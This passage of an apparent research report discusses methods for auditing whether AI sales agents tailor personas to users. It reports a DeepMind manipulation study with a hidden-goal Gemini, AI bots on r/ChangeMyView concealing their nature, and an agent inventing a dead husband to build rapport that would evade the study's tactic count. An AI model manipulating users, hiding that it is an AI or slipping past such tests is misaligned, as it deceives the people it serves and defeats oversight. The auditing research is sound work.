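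A second test by Chen and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They altered the model's internal numbers in the direction that a probe associated with a trait, then asked questions whose answers might depend on that trait. With their best probes, the answers changed as expected for 93% to 100% of the questions. Before the change, the model's answer to a question about travel to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted the numbers toward low social class, the answer was that there were no direct flights. The test shows that such a direction can steer the model's answers, but not how much it does so in an ordinary conversation, because the artificial change may be larger than any that occurs in normal use.

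The researchers turned their probes into a dashboard that shows the model's estimates about the user during a chat and lets the user change them. It could show the widow that the model classifies her as an older woman on a modest income, but not whether that classification determined the agent's accent. A shop could also keep its guesses in a customer database and choose the voice with separate software, in which case a probe of the language model might find nothing.

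An outsider who can read a model's internal state still needs to observe its behavior, because the two don't always match. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that stating a user's identity changes which answers a Llama model gives, even though its internal knowledge stays comparable.

### Developers' tests for manipulation

Some developers test their models for manipulation before or around release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. For some of these participants, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics. A control group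 read information cards instead.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and 8.8% when not. But the instruction did not significantly increase the number of people who changed their minds about a policy or acted on their views. Counting suspicious behaviour is therefore a poor way to estimate its effect, so the 16-point difference in the Seville example should be treated cautiously as evidence of harm.

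The researchers counted eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Pretending to resemble the user was not among them, so an agent could invent a dead husband in every conversation to seem like the user and still get a low score. A developer's test also covers the model with the developer's own instructions, so it would not reveal what a shop had told the same model to do.

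The basic design would suit testing matched personas, because it assigns real people at random and measures both what they believe and what they do with small sums of money. Researchers would need to replace the manipulation instructions with matched, mismatched and neutral personas.

### Provenance marks and AI-text detectors

Tools for identifying synthetic content can help show that a machine produced it, but not that a persona was matched to the user. A provenance mark is a hidden signal or signed record that identifies an image, recording or text as AI-generated. A detector works without a mark and estimates from the content itself whether it is AI-generated.

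A mark that identifies a voice as AI-generated can't show that a shop tailored the persona, because a synthetic voice would carry the same mark whether the shop used it for every customer or picked it for one. The sales agent has to disclose that it is an AI anyway, so the customer would learn nothing new from the mark. A shop could also match customers with recordings of human actors, which would carry no AI mark.

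A detailed provenance record might show that software created the agent's face seconds after the customer logged in. The shop might have designed the face to match her, or it might generate a random face for every visitor. Only a comparison between customers could distinguish the two.

AI-text detectors are more useful when the AI hides that it is an AI, as the bots on r/ChangeMyView did. They can help an auditor find suspicious accounts. She can then compare the identities each account claims in different conversations. Detectors also make mistakes, particularly on short or edited text, so a positive result on one forum comment is weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

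### What fictional customers miss

An auditor can run thousands of tests cheaply by sending messages to a model through its programming interface (API), but the responses may differ from what customers see. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes earlier research in which the same prompts got different responses from a model without memory than from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. Auditors therefore have to use a shop's website to find out how its agent behaves.

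Auditors also have to account for memory, because a personal assistant may adapt to what it has learned about someone over months, while a new account has no history. All the accounts in the X audit were new, and its authors warn that the platform may treat established users differently. Auditors can write a fictional history, but the invented user may be more consistent and more stereotyped than a real one.

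Volunteers with real accounts avoid this problem. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) asked people to paste set prompts into their own ChatGPT accounts, starting a new chat for each question. Their histories are real, but volunteers differ in many ways at once, so a difference between the answers given to widows and married women might come from age or income. A stronger design would have each volunteer ask the same questions with the assistant's memory on and off, or before and after deleting one remembered fact. Comparing each volunteer's two sets of answers would separate the effect of memory from that of other traits.

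Fictional customers can also change the behaviour auditors are trying to measure. When Google DeepMind's researchers replaced human participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative tactics more often. An audit that uses simulated customers might therefore find more rapport-building than real customers would encounter.

A company might also recognise the test accounts and block them, or show them only its ordinary assistant. Morosini and colleagues tried to avoid detection by adding human-like delays, creating accounts gradually and giving each one an internet address in its supposed location. Some accounts were still temporarily locked. If one kind of profile were locked more often than the other, the remaining accounts would not be comparable, so the researchers checked for this and found no sign of it.

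Test accounts may break a platform's terms of use. The X researchers consulted a law clinic and cite a US court decision that they say allowed this for research. Even if the test is legal, a platform could still close the accounts, and the law differs between countries.

Using volunteers reduces the need for fake accounts but creates a privacy problem, because their chats may mention illness, debt or a death in the family. Removing a volunteer's messages from the transcript is not enough to protect her. If the agent replies "I lost my husband too", a reader can still tell that she is a widow.
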